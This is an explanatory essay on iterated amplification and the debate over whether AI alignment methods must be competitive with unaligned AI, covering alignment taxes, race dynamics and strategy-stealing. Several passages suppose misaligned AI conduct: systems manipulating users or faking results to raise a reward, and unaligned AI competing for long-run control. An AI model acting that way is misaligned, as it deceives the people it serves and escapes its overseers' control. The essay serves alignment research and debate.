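# The competitiveness requirement in amplification-based AI alignment

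## How iterated amplification works and what "competitive" means

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, described most of its parts in essays from 2016 onward. In each round of training, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. The next model is then trained to give the same answers.

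Christiano required any such method to produce AI about as capable and as cheap as AI built without regard for safety, because otherwise developers would use the unsafe kind. Researchers have disputed whether an alignment method has to meet this requirement, and whether one that works through human-sized steps of reasoning could. Both disputes depend on details of the training process and on the word "competitive", which writers have used to mean different things.

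### Where human feedback runs out

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing, in order to improve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. For a game of Go, a program can check who won. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or rate the system's attempt. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can do the whole task or understand enough of it to judge an attempt. We could judge an economic policy by the growth that follows, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years will learn very slowly.

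In practice, developers then use a measurable proxy for what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well be correlated at first, but if a system optimizes the satisfaction score hard enough, maintaining false appearances or manipulating users may raise it faster than helping them.

Ought, a non-profit that studied how to apply machine learning to human deliberation, made the same point about end-to-end training, which means optimising a whole model on its final results with no requirement on how it reasons in between. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* uses the example of a request for advice on investing $100,000 to do the most social good. A developer could train a model on pairs of tasks and human-written solutions, but the training data would only be as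 good as what humans can write. The developer could instead reward whichever advice looks best to a human reader, but the model would then get better at looking right, which is a different skill from being right. Ought concedes that both schemes are straw men, since nobody would apply sophisticated algorithms so crudely, but they show the problems a better scheme has to avoid.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a trade-off between safety and ability. Training a system to imitate people closely is less risky but yields only roughly human ability. A system trained to discover its own strategies can go well past human ability, but this requires an objective that covers everything people care about, and any objective people specify will be somewhat wrong. Amplification is an attempt to reach superhuman ability using only the less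 risky kind of training step.

### One round, on one question

Suppose Dana has ten minutes to answer the question "Should we repair our old car or replace it this year?" She can consult copies of a model that answers simple questions fairly well. She asks one copy what repairs on a car of that age will probably cost over the next two years, another what a decent used replacement costs, and a third how much her family can spend without using its emergency savings. She immediately gets back $2,400, $9,000 and $6,000, and concludes that the family should repair the car.

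This is the amplification half of the round. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. The session record contains the original question, each subquestion with its answer, and Dana's conclusion.

The other half is distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower process. The developer collects the questions and final answers from sessions on many topics, leaves out the subquestions, and trains X to answer each question directly. If the training works, the new model can answer the car question in one step, without helpers, about as well as Dana did with three. In the next round, Dana can take on a larger question, such as how the family should plan its finances for the next five years, and ask a copy of the new model about the car as one of the subquestions.

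The process can start with an untrained X that answers at random. Dana ignores it at first and answers what she can alone, and X learns to copy those easy answers. She then does slightly better with X's help than without it, and X learns the slightly better answers. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the person with helpers is always modestly smarter than the model alone, and the model keeps learning to match her as she improves.

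Human time is expensive, so their design adds a second model, H′, which learns to choose subquestions and combine the answers as Dana does. H′ then works with X to produce most of the training data, while the real person supplies a smaller number of sessions to keep H′ accurate as X changes. Splitting a question and combining the answers is easier than answering it from scratch, so the hope is that H′ can learn this from far fewer examples than the full task would need.

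The loop resembles the one behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then trains to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner, amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how Dana picks her questions and weighs the replies, which is why a human has to be in the loop.

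Iterated amplification depends on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states. People must be able to break a piece of a task into clear smaller components, even when they cannot do or judge the whole task. They must also be able to do very small instances of the task themselves. In OpenAI's example, a person splits the defence of a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways these might interact. The smallest tasks are ones a person can do, such as judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

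Distillation can go beyond imitation, with the human and helpers acting as an overseer that scores the new model's behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls it a common misconception that the plan consists only of imitation. On Zhu's account, imitation mainly gives each new model a starting point. Most of the assurance of good behaviour comes from rewards and from occasional thorough audits, in which the overseer makes the model justify what it did. The new model should end up stronger than the last one but much weaker than the overseer that audits it.

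### What the rounds add up to

Repeating amplification and distillation rapidly increases the number of people the model can stand in for. Suppose each person asks three subquestions and distillation loses nothing. After the first round, the model stands in for one person working alone. After the second, it stands in for a person with three such helpers, or four people in all. The third round gives 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and n rounds give (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 29,524 for ten rounds. A session in the tenth round still takes only one human and three calls to a model, because each call already includes the work of the earlier rounds.

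Christiano and colleagues treat the decomposition as an artefact of training that the final model does not keep. They expect that the model may solve a problem quite differently, perhaps by heuristics that take in the whole problem at once. They consider this important to the method because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than tackling it whole. Cotra notes that the end product is just another trained model, so it is reasonable to expect it to run about as efficiently as one trained the ordinary way. She leaves open how efficient the training itself would be.

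*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) derives the limit of these rounds using Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Each round trains M to imitate Amp(M), and the next round uses the improved M. The process settles only when M = Amp(M), meaning that the model answers exactly as a person with access to that model would. Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

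No one could build HCH, because reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. It is useful as an idealisation because it replaces a vague question about what the imitation-based version of the method could achieve at best with a more precise one about which problems an endless tree of people could solve.

Ought used the term "factored cognition" for the general idea of splitting a hard task into small, mostly independent pieces, each solved by someone who sees little of the context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies also get 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers appear immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, then 10,101 people, including you, already put roughly 2,500 hours of work into an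 answer that takes you 15 minutes.

None of the copies has time to learn. Each one starts with only the information in its question and is gone once it has replied. Ought asked whether enough of these short pieces of work, combined in the right way, could solve any problem to any standard, and thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. If they could, any task that takes a person years of study could be done without that study. Ought still considered the goal worth pursuing, because a method that falls short of it might scale well in practice.

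Much of the later argument concerns human-style decomposition, a strict form of the idea in which a person could carry out and understand every step. End-to-end training has no such restriction. Iterated amplification falls between the two, because its training targets come from human-style steps but the model that learns from them may reach them by any internal process.

### What "competitive" asks for

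In February 2017, Christiano remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one has to give up. Ideally, he said, one would give up nothing, and aligned AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. He set out three conditions for this: aligning a system should not require extra engineering for each domain in which it works, should not take much more data or computation, and should not force developers to use particular techniques or keep them from using others.

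The condition about techniques is demanding. A method might add almost no overhead but be safe only as long as nobody trains the system on the long-run results of its actions. If most of the capability turns out to come from such training, the method fails the condition despite its low overhead.

Christiano also gave a more exact version, in which the overhead has to be sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and extra running costs should shrink toward zero as AI systems become more powerful. For example, if the overhead equals the square root of the total budget, a project of a million units spends a thousand on alignment, or 0.1%, and a project of a trillion units spends a million, or 0.0001%. This meets the requirement, but a flat 10% overhead does not, even though many people would call it modest.

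Later writers distinguished several meanings of competitiveness. Hubinger, who calls it "a bit of a murky concept", divides it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to build a system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. For amplification by imitation, Hubinger says performance competitiveness depends on what HCH can solve. His standard for training competitiveness is less strict than Christiano's, since a team can lose part of its lead and still meet it.

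Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it can be ready as early as they are, or not much later. From a quick search of the AI Alignment Forum, where much of this discussion took place, he got the impression that people who said "competitive" usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

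A hypothetical product shows how much these can differ. A company sells an AI that reviews contracts. It cost $100 million to train, charges $1 per contract, catches 95% of the errors and went on sale in January. A second company builds an aligned version by iterated amplification. This version costs $105 million to train and matches the first product on price and on errors caught, but the many rounds of training delay it by a year. It passes on performance by Kokotajlo's measures, comes very close on cost and fails on date. It also passes on performance by Hubinger's measures, but it passes on training only if its developer had a large enough head start to absorb the delay, such as eighteen months rather than three.

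Suppose the second company skips the last distillation and sells the slow version, which makes forty model calls per contract. The product arrives on time and catches just as many errors, but it costs $40 a contract. Under Kokotajlo's scheme, this is a cost problem. Hubinger's scheme has no obvious category for it, because the training was affordable and the product does its job. It would count as a failure under Hubinger's scheme only if the price kept customers from using the product for the work they intended.

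How much each kind of competitiveness matters depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that world, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. If AI instead took over the economy gradually across decades, the delay would hardly matter, and small differences in price and quality would decide the outcome. He tentatively rated amplification as decent on date competitiveness and weaker on cost and performance.

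### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that someone accepts to make an AI system aligned, so it measures how far a method falls short of being competitive. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong counts developers' time and extra computation as well as money. It describes a range from no tax, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all its usefulness.

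In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early language models, divides the tax much as Kokotajlo does. A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and expense of the work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay. He also proposes measuring the performance tax by how much more computation the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

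InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is an early and fairly simple example of alignment. Leike roughly guesses that developing it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. He says the first pass took about nine months, and later ones could take three because the team reused data and code. The model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but most customers preferred it, so for them the performance tax was negative.

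| | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the finished system can do | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Cost of building it | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Cost of running it | No separate term | Cost | Performance tax, as extra computation |
| When it arrives | Training competitiveness, through the team's lead | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |

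Recent technical work often uses the phrase more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the test score, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for both the loss of general ability and the difficulty of implementing a technique, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that keep both low.

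Δ_tax is convenient because anyone with the two models can compute it. But it compares a model with its earlier version, whereas Christiano's standard compares it with the best AI that could be built by any means. A method could have a Δ_tax of zero and still not be competitive if it left every test score unchanged but worked only on a type of model that other types already outperform.

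## The case that a safe method must match unaligned AI

In 2017 Christiano gave two reasons for requiring a safe method to match the best AI that anyone could build by any means. First, developers who use a less efficient method will lose ground to those who use a more efficient but riskier one, unless everybody agrees to accept the loss of efficiency. Second, researchers judging their own work can easily see that a method loses some efficiency but can rarely tell how much. He knew the standard was demanding, and said he would rather have people attack the strong version than quietly settle for a milder one.

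### The race

The argument from competition runs in five steps:

1. Developers do not know how to build AI that is as effective as possible and also reliably does what people want.
2. Until they do, anyone who wants reliable control has to give up some effectiveness.
3. Developers differ in how much risk they will accept, so the most effective systems will come from whoever accepts the most.
4. Effective systems bring in money and influence, so careful developers either fall behind or drop their precautions.
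5. Only an agreement that binds every serious developer can stop this, and the more safety costs, the harder such an agreement is to reach and keep.

Christiano concluded that researchers should minimize the efficiency lost to safety. He expected society to be able and willing to give up some efficiency, but wanted the loss to be small enough that an agreement remained feasible.

Nearly all of these steps are empirical claims that could turn out false. For example, making a system safe might not make it less competitive, as was the case with InstructGPT for most of its customers. Christiano worries about much more capable systems, for which human approval is a poorer guide to what is good.

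The argument would also fail if unaligned AI were useless, since nobody would race to build it. In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised a version of this objection with Christiano, suggesting that people would surely notice moderately bad behaviour and fix it before anything terrible happened. Christiano answered with the example of an employee who cares only about performance reviews. The employee can still do a lot of good work, because that is usually the easiest way to get a good review. If the employee fakes some numbers one week and the employer finds out the next, the employer can start judging each week's work a month later. This fixes every problem anyone has seen so far, but the employee still cares only about the review. On this account, badly aligned AI could be profitable for years, and customers would have little reason to avoid it.

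Christiano stated the race premise most strongly in the 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Competitive pressure, he said, "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could use its own land and resources to develop AI as slowly as it liked. He argued that in reality most resources, particularly in space, are still unclaimed, and that whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them. A country ten years ahead would expand into space first and end up with more, even without a war.

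He then qualified this by saying that many people would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals, because they want nicer things next year. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. An agreement between rivals would do little about that remaining third, but a safe method that had no disadvantages compared with unsafe ones would deal with the whole problem.

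By 2021 he was making the argument in terms of delegation. He told Filan that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who worry about it have nobody comparable to give the work to instead. Holding back some kinds of AI would mean giving up a lot of value, and every developer could say that if it stopped, someone else would carry on and do it worse. He also thought society copes better with a risk when there is something specific to ask for. A regulator can require a particular training method that costs almost nothing, but it is much harder to act on a warning that AI is dangerous and developers should perhaps do less of it.

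### Why agreements are hard

Christiano's case depends heavily on the claim that coordination is difficult. In 2017 he said only that enforcing such rules is a headache within one country and worse between countries, since a country that handicapped its own AI industry could be overtaken by a less prudent one. He gave more detail to 80,000 Hours. Suppose two firms agree that neither will build AI below some standard of safety. To prove it is complying, one firm has to show the other so much that the other could take its research. Even showing all the code that runs on a computing cluster would not be enough, because a hidden team could be writing the real code while the visible work served as cover.

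The firms could instead let everything leak and develop AI jointly. The others would then have to compensate the firm that had been ahead, or that firm would have to give up its advantage for a safer world. He thought this could work if the rivals knew they were about even, but would be hard if, say, the United States and China each believed they were in the lead.

This premise could weaken without any progress in alignment. If firms could check each other's training without learning each other's secrets, they could more easily keep using a safe method that was costlier. The premise would also weaken if AI development needed so much money that only a few firms could afford it, which Christiano thought possible because of economies of scale in training large models.

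The race also matters less if one developer is far ahead, because that developer can use a safer but less competitive method and still win. Christiano thought this unlikely. He expected AI to improve gradually, by which he meant something like two years between AI having a very large economic effect and AI doing everything. The first developer to build human-level AI would then release it into a world with many systems almost as good. He put the chance that a developer could gain a decisive advantage at about one in four, where others might say two in three, and he was not confident in either figure.

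Gradual progress makes the technical standard harder to meet in one respect, because developers in a crowded market need safe AI for whatever people want done, including tasks where nobody can clearly define success. A developer with a huge lead could instead pick a few tasks that its safe method handles well. But a gradual transition also gives everyone more chances to see systems fail and learn from it.

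Christiano thought that differences in how people behave, such as how much they invest in safety and whether they reach agreements, would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance. One could therefore accept the preceding argument and still conclude that the effort should go into politics. But Christiano considered a 10% increase in that research "incredibly cheap", whereas an equally large change in how people behave would be a huge undertaking. Reducing what developers give up to be safe is also one of the few things researchers can contribute to an agreement before anyone is ready to negotiate it.

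### Honesty about costs

The second argument would apply even if there were only one AI developer. Researchers can usually tell easily that a method is uncompetitive, for instance because it forbids some technique, but they have no good way to tell how uncompetitive it will be with future AI.

Suppose a method requires an AI to justify every proposal in terms that a person can follow. Christiano described to 80,000 Hours an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no human understands. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently rule out many things the AI could do for them.

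If nearly every good design has an explanation that people can follow, the rule sacrifices very little. If most of the best designs have none, it could sacrifice most of the benefit of superhuman AI. Nobody can settle this in advance by thinking about it, and the person who invented the method will be tempted to underestimate the loss. Researchers who aim to lose nothing avoid having to estimate the loss. They only have to check whether the method forbids any technique or needs extra resources, which is much easier.

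Christiano applied the same reasoning to two other demands he made of alignment methods. They should be secure, meaning they work even in the worst possible circumstances, and scalable, meaning they keep working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. He wanted these standards, like competitiveness, to stay clear even when the future is uncertain.

He also thought that a method that works with every foreseeable technique is more likely to work with unforeseen ones. He told 80,000 Hours that, for this purpose, an alignment researcher can treat machine learning as a black box. It takes inputs and produces outputs, someone scores the outputs, and the box adjusts itself to score better. A safe method that relies only on this could still work after large changes in how engineers build the box.

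This second argument is mainly a rule for doing research. Its empirical part is the claim that researchers tend to underestimate overhead they cannot measure, which is plausible, but Christiano offered no data for it. The argument gives a reason to distrust an estimate of 10% overhead until someone has built the system and measured it, but it cannot show that a method with that overhead would fail in practice. Developers can measure the overhead for existing models, as Leike roughly did for InstructGPT, so the argument applies mostly to methods meant for future AI.

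The standard might be impossible to meet. In 2017 Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle, but he thought that if there was one, researchers should identify it precisely, so that they could do more useful work and society could prepare for a world where no method meets the standard. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He was most interested in criticism that considered the natural fixes for a problem and showed that they fail too.

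In the same post he described the long-term goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned version that works nearly as well. For the time being he was trying to compete with only two techniques. One was model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The other was the kind of learning and planning used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's general game-playing program. That year he also described one such system in detail as an unaligned benchmark, a specific and possibly unsafe training method to measure a safe one against.

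This was a sensible way to start, but it brings back some of the guesswork that the honesty argument was supposed to remove, because somebody has to judge how much the excluded kinds of AI will matter. One commenter on *Prize for probable problems* thought a method should at least keep up with small variations on itself. If a version of iterated amplification that splits tasks into larger, riskier pieces performs better, the safe version has a competitor that its own designers could build.

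### A share that falls towards zero

A method can pass Christiano's sublinear test even if the share of resources that goes to alignment falls much more slowly than in the square-root example.

Suppose a project has total resources C, in any unit, and spends C^0.9 of them on alignment. The share is then

C^0.9 / C = C^−0.1

For a project of a million (10^6) units, this is 10^−0.6, or about 25%. For a trillion (10^12) units, it is 10^−1.2, or about 6%. Every tenfold increase in resources cuts the share by about a fifth.

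| Total resources C | Alignment costs C^0.9 | Share | With a fixed 30% | With a fixed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | about 251,000 | 25% | 30% | 1% |
| 10^12 | about 63 billion | 6.3% | 30% | 1% |
| 10^18 | about 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.6% | 30% | 1% |
| 10^20 | 10^18 | 1% | 30% | 1% |

The resources used for alignment grow about 250,000-fold between the first two rows, but the method still passes because everything else grows a million-fold.

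As the last column shows, a method with a constant 1% overhead fails the test because that share never falls, even though its overhead is lower than the passing method's for any project smaller than 10^20 units. A developer choosing between the two this year would have good reason to pick the one that fails. The test is therefore a poor guide to which method will be more competitive at a particular project size, and is better at showing whether overhead will remain a problem however far AI progresses.

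The trend matters partly because a safety method may break each time the underlying learning improves, and researchers would then have to keep spending money on repairs. Christiano considered this acceptable if the cost of repairs stayed modest compared with the money spent on making AI more capable. But he thought it would be easy to be too optimistic about that, as with any other cost. A method that researchers work out once and then apply to ever larger systems will tend to take up a falling share of spending.

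### One-off costs and lasting costs

Trends also matter because growth compounds. Suppose two groups use AI to expand their resources, and each starts with 100 units. The group that ignores safety grows by 50% a year and has about 5,770 units after ten years.

If the careful group takes a one-off loss of 30 units at the start and then also grows by 50% a year, it has about 4,040 units after ten years. That is 70% of what the careless group has, and the proportion stays the same from the first day to a century later.

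Now suppose the careful group loses nothing at the start, but its method slows its growth to 40% a year. For the first five years this is the better option. But after ten years the group has about 2,890 units, half as much as its rival. The gap is fourfold after twenty years and nearly eightfold after thirty. A small lasting reduction in growth will eventually outweigh any one-off loss that the group could survive.

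Using a fixed share of resources on alignment can create this kind of lasting disadvantage. Suppose the careless group grows by 50% a year by reinvesting everything. If the careful group uses 20% of its resources on alignment each year and reinvests the rest, it grows by 40%. If alignment instead takes C^0.9 of the careful group's C units of resources, and both groups start with a trillion units, the careful group's growth rate rises back towards 50%, and the gap levels off when the careless group is about 1.7 times as large.

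One can also express a one-off cost as a delay. Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in roughly a year. At that rate, a method that doubles the cost puts its user about a year behind, and one that adds 30% puts them about four and a half months behind. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast everything else is changing. Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. A year's delay could take up anywhere from a fifth of that period to all of it.

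The growth rates above are invented. Whether a real alignment method would impose a one-time or a lasting disadvantage is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between methods.

### Strategy-stealing

The argument so far explains why people would abandon an uncompetitive method. It does not show that a competitive one would keep them safe, since some developers might build unaligned AI anyway. To argue that it would, Christiano relied on an idea from game theory.

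In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow the same strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for a square the first player already held, any other free square would do. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

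Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this to competition with AI. The assumption is that people with aligned AI and similar resources could use any plan that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future. The reasoning is that many plans are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants a flourishing society can both start by acquiring and protecting money and computers, then decide later how to use them.

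Suppose ten groups have equal resources. Nine use aligned AI, and the tenth has lost control to an unaligned one. If every group can copy the others' plans, none has an advantage, and each can expect about a tenth of the influence over the future, which leaves people with about nine tenths. Christiano had similarly guessed in an interview with 80,000 Hours the year before that if only 10% of AI systems were aligned, people would get roughly 10% of the value they would get if all of them were. He had no strong preference between a certain tenth of the value and a one-in-ten chance of all of it.

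If the nine groups with aligned AI are less competitive, growing by 40% a year while the unaligned AI grows by 50%, their combined share falls from 90% to 82% after ten years and to 22% after fifty. This happens even though they never lose a battle or make a mistake, because they cannot carry out the faster plan.

The assumption could fail if an unaligned AI's plan depends on inaccessible information, which a model knows and uses but people can't check directly or obtain by training on things they can check. It could also fail if people want something that is hard to combine with such a plan. Wei Dai pointed to a tension between safety and competitiveness. Christiano wanted AI that stays under its user's control and serves the user's short-term preferences. But users make mistakes and do not understand subtle strategies, and an AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than an unaligned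 AI that plans for the long run. Dai suspected Christiano of using a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness.

Christiano replied that he meant something closer to gaining influence that the user can later use for any purpose, while keeping the user in control of it, than to instructions such as "start a car company". Nor would the AI be limited to what its user knows about how to do this. It would learn from an even smarter overseer, made up of people and AI systems, whose judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything an unaligned AI knows. Strategy-stealing cannot independently support amplification, because it relies on such an overseer being possible, which still has to be settled in the argument over decomposition.

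People might also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, and spend resources today that the AI would save. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long run, and worried in particular that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

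The argument from symmetry assumes that one side's gain is always the other side's loss, which is false when both can lose. One critic illustrated this with a game. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Player B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise, so B does not care whether A wins or both lose. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60% chance of making A win and a 40% chance of making both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, but the button now has a 60% chance of making B win. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

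B will press if given the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A has every option B has and can use them first, but still does best by surrendering. If people fear a ruined world more than an unaligned AI does, equally capable AI may not be enough to protect their share.

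## The case that a costlier safe method could still be used

Many researchers agreed with Christiano that safety would impose some burden on developers and that those who accepted it would be at a competitive disadvantage, but they doubted that the burden had to be close to zero. A developer that is ahead can give up some of its lead for safety, and a government can impose the same burden on every developer. How large the burden can be depends partly on how AI develops and partly on how much developers will tolerate.

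### A goal that nobody can show to be impossible

Christiano's 2017 post *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* set out requirements for competitiveness, security and scalability, and anticipated the objection that they were too strict. He thought there was a significant probability that researchers could meet all three, or come close enough that they would only have to weaken the goals slightly.

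A commenter under the post thought the demands were very hard to meet and perhaps unnecessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for something known to be sufficient, and to relax it only after finding a fundamental obstacle. But a goal can be impossible without anyone being able to tell. The commenter imagined researchers trying for several years to guarantee that an AI system will never fail catastrophically, without succeeding or learning why they can't. In this scenario, the systems that people actually train turn out to be reliable enough, which makes most of the research useless.

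The commenter's example concerns security, but the competitiveness requirement has the same problem. Suppose a team takes two years to find a safe method that costs 8% more than the unsafe one, then spends six years trying to eliminate the extra cost. It neither succeeds nor proves that success is impossible. If developers would have paid the extra 8% all along, the team could have spent those six years on something else.

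Christiano's plan doesn't really cover this case, because it relies on researchers eventually finding out if a goal is impossible. The commenter was pessimistic about that, since finding a fundamental obstacle would mostly take conceptual thinking, and theory and experiments tend to give researchers intuitions about what is hard rather than the firm knowledge Christiano wanted. The commenter held this view tentatively because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

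Wasted years mattered more in 2017 because the field was small. Christiano wrote that a lack of time and labour was holding alignment research back, and that almost nobody was working on amplification. But the commenter's objection depends on the claim that developers would accept the 8%, which thinking about alignment methods cannot establish.

### One task, done safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is usually more pessimistic about alignment than Christiano, but he asks for much less. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would settle for a powerful AI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. This is the standard he has in mind when he calls alignment lethally difficult, not proving a system safe or giving it exactly human values. He calls a task pivotal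 if it prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, which he offers as a rough gauge of the power needed, not as a plan.

An AI built for a single job does not have to win customers or stay competitive in the economy for decades. It could still do that job if it cost ten times as much to run as its rivals and was worse at nearly everything else. In Kokotajlo's terms, cost hardly matters, and performance matters only up to the level the job requires.

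Yudkowsky's milder standard still leaves very little room for delay. He expects that two years after the first developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, he said that the added difficulties of alignment could very plausibly take an extra two years. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A careless team can test whether the program works and train against the test. A careful team must also make sure that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals, and there is no simple test for that. If both figures are right, the careful team finishes its safe system just as five rivals become dangerous.

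Christiano replied that critics should compare research programmes by the same goal. Discussing MIRI's work in 2017, he said that he would rather have aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI than count on one group gaining control of the world, but that his approach did not strictly require competitiveness. If one decisive task is enough, amplification too has to be good enough only for that task. Another participant thought the two programmes still differed. MIRI hoped that deeper understanding might produce a better way to build AI, which other developers would adopt for their own reasons, whereas a developer using amplification would always have to worry about rivals whose AI had a careless overseer or none. A third participant expected large trade-offs between safety and performance to persist, and concluded that the only way to compete was to be the front-runner.

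Christiano's concession makes his position easier to defend. He wants researchers to aim for a safe method with almost no overhead, but he does not hold that every method with more overhead must fail. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about how likely anyone is to have a usable lead, which Christiano thought improbable, and about whether the leader could acceptably use that lead on everyone else's behalf.

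### A protected period

A reviewer of Christiano's later essay on inaccessible information suspected that safety and performance inherently trade off. For example, two AI systems might advise investment funds. The first learned to maximise the fund's value and uses everything it has learned about markets, including patterns no one could explain. The second, produced by amplification by imitation, works out what a person would conclude after thinking for a long time and recommends that. Even if the person's conclusion is sound, the second system reaches its recommendation less directly and does without anything the first knows that the person would never have worked out.

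Christiano agreed that aligned AI would not be competitive if it could not use such knowledge, and he was looking for ways to bring it out. The reviewer expected any such method to create either a new vulnerability to attack or a new loss of performance. The detour is a good reason to expect a penalty from imitation, but it is weaker evidence about methods nobody has invented yet. In 2017, Christiano planned to keep looking until he saw a hard obstruction.

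The reviewer hoped for a period in which people have aligned superhuman AI and nobody deploys unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world. People would use this time to set up a system of defence. The alignment tax could be large during this period because there would be no unaligned rival to exploit it.

Defenders who start with more computing power could still lose their advantage if an unaligned AI grows faster. Suppose they hold 90% of the world's computing power and the unaligned AI holds the other 10%, but their own AI gets only half as much done per unit of computing power. Their effective advantage is then 45 to 10. If the defenders grow by 40% a year and the unaligned AI grows by 50%, that advantage is gone in about 22 years. To prevent this, the defenders would have to limit the unaligned AI's growth, or the alignment tax would have to fall in the meantime.

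Somebody also has to keep unaligned AI out during the protected period. That takes either a binding agreement or one group with a long lead, and Christiano thought both were hard to get. The reviewer's plan could work with an expensive method, but it needs the kind of coordination that a cheap method was meant to make easier.

A shorter head start might be enough if people used it to find a better method. Kokotajlo suggested this for amplification. He thought a system that could do anything useful a person could do with a lot of time would still be substantially less capable than full superintelligence, but that people could use it to solve alignment and then build something more capable. The person he was debating thought trillions of such systems would probably get humanity out of danger by solving ordinary problems quickly and making coordination easier, as long as nothing went badly wrong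 first. On this view, developers need to tolerate the tax only for a while. How long depends on whether the safe systems can improve alignment faster than unsafe systems elsewhere can improve themselves.

### How the speed of takeoff changes the requirement

The kind of lead that would help depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Besides the sudden and gradual takeoffs described earlier, Kokotajlo sketched a "Final Conflict", in which several powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, mostly through propaganda and shifting alliances. In that scenario, a poorer faction that plans further ahead can beat a richer one, so every faction wants the most capable AI advisers and hardly cares what they cost.

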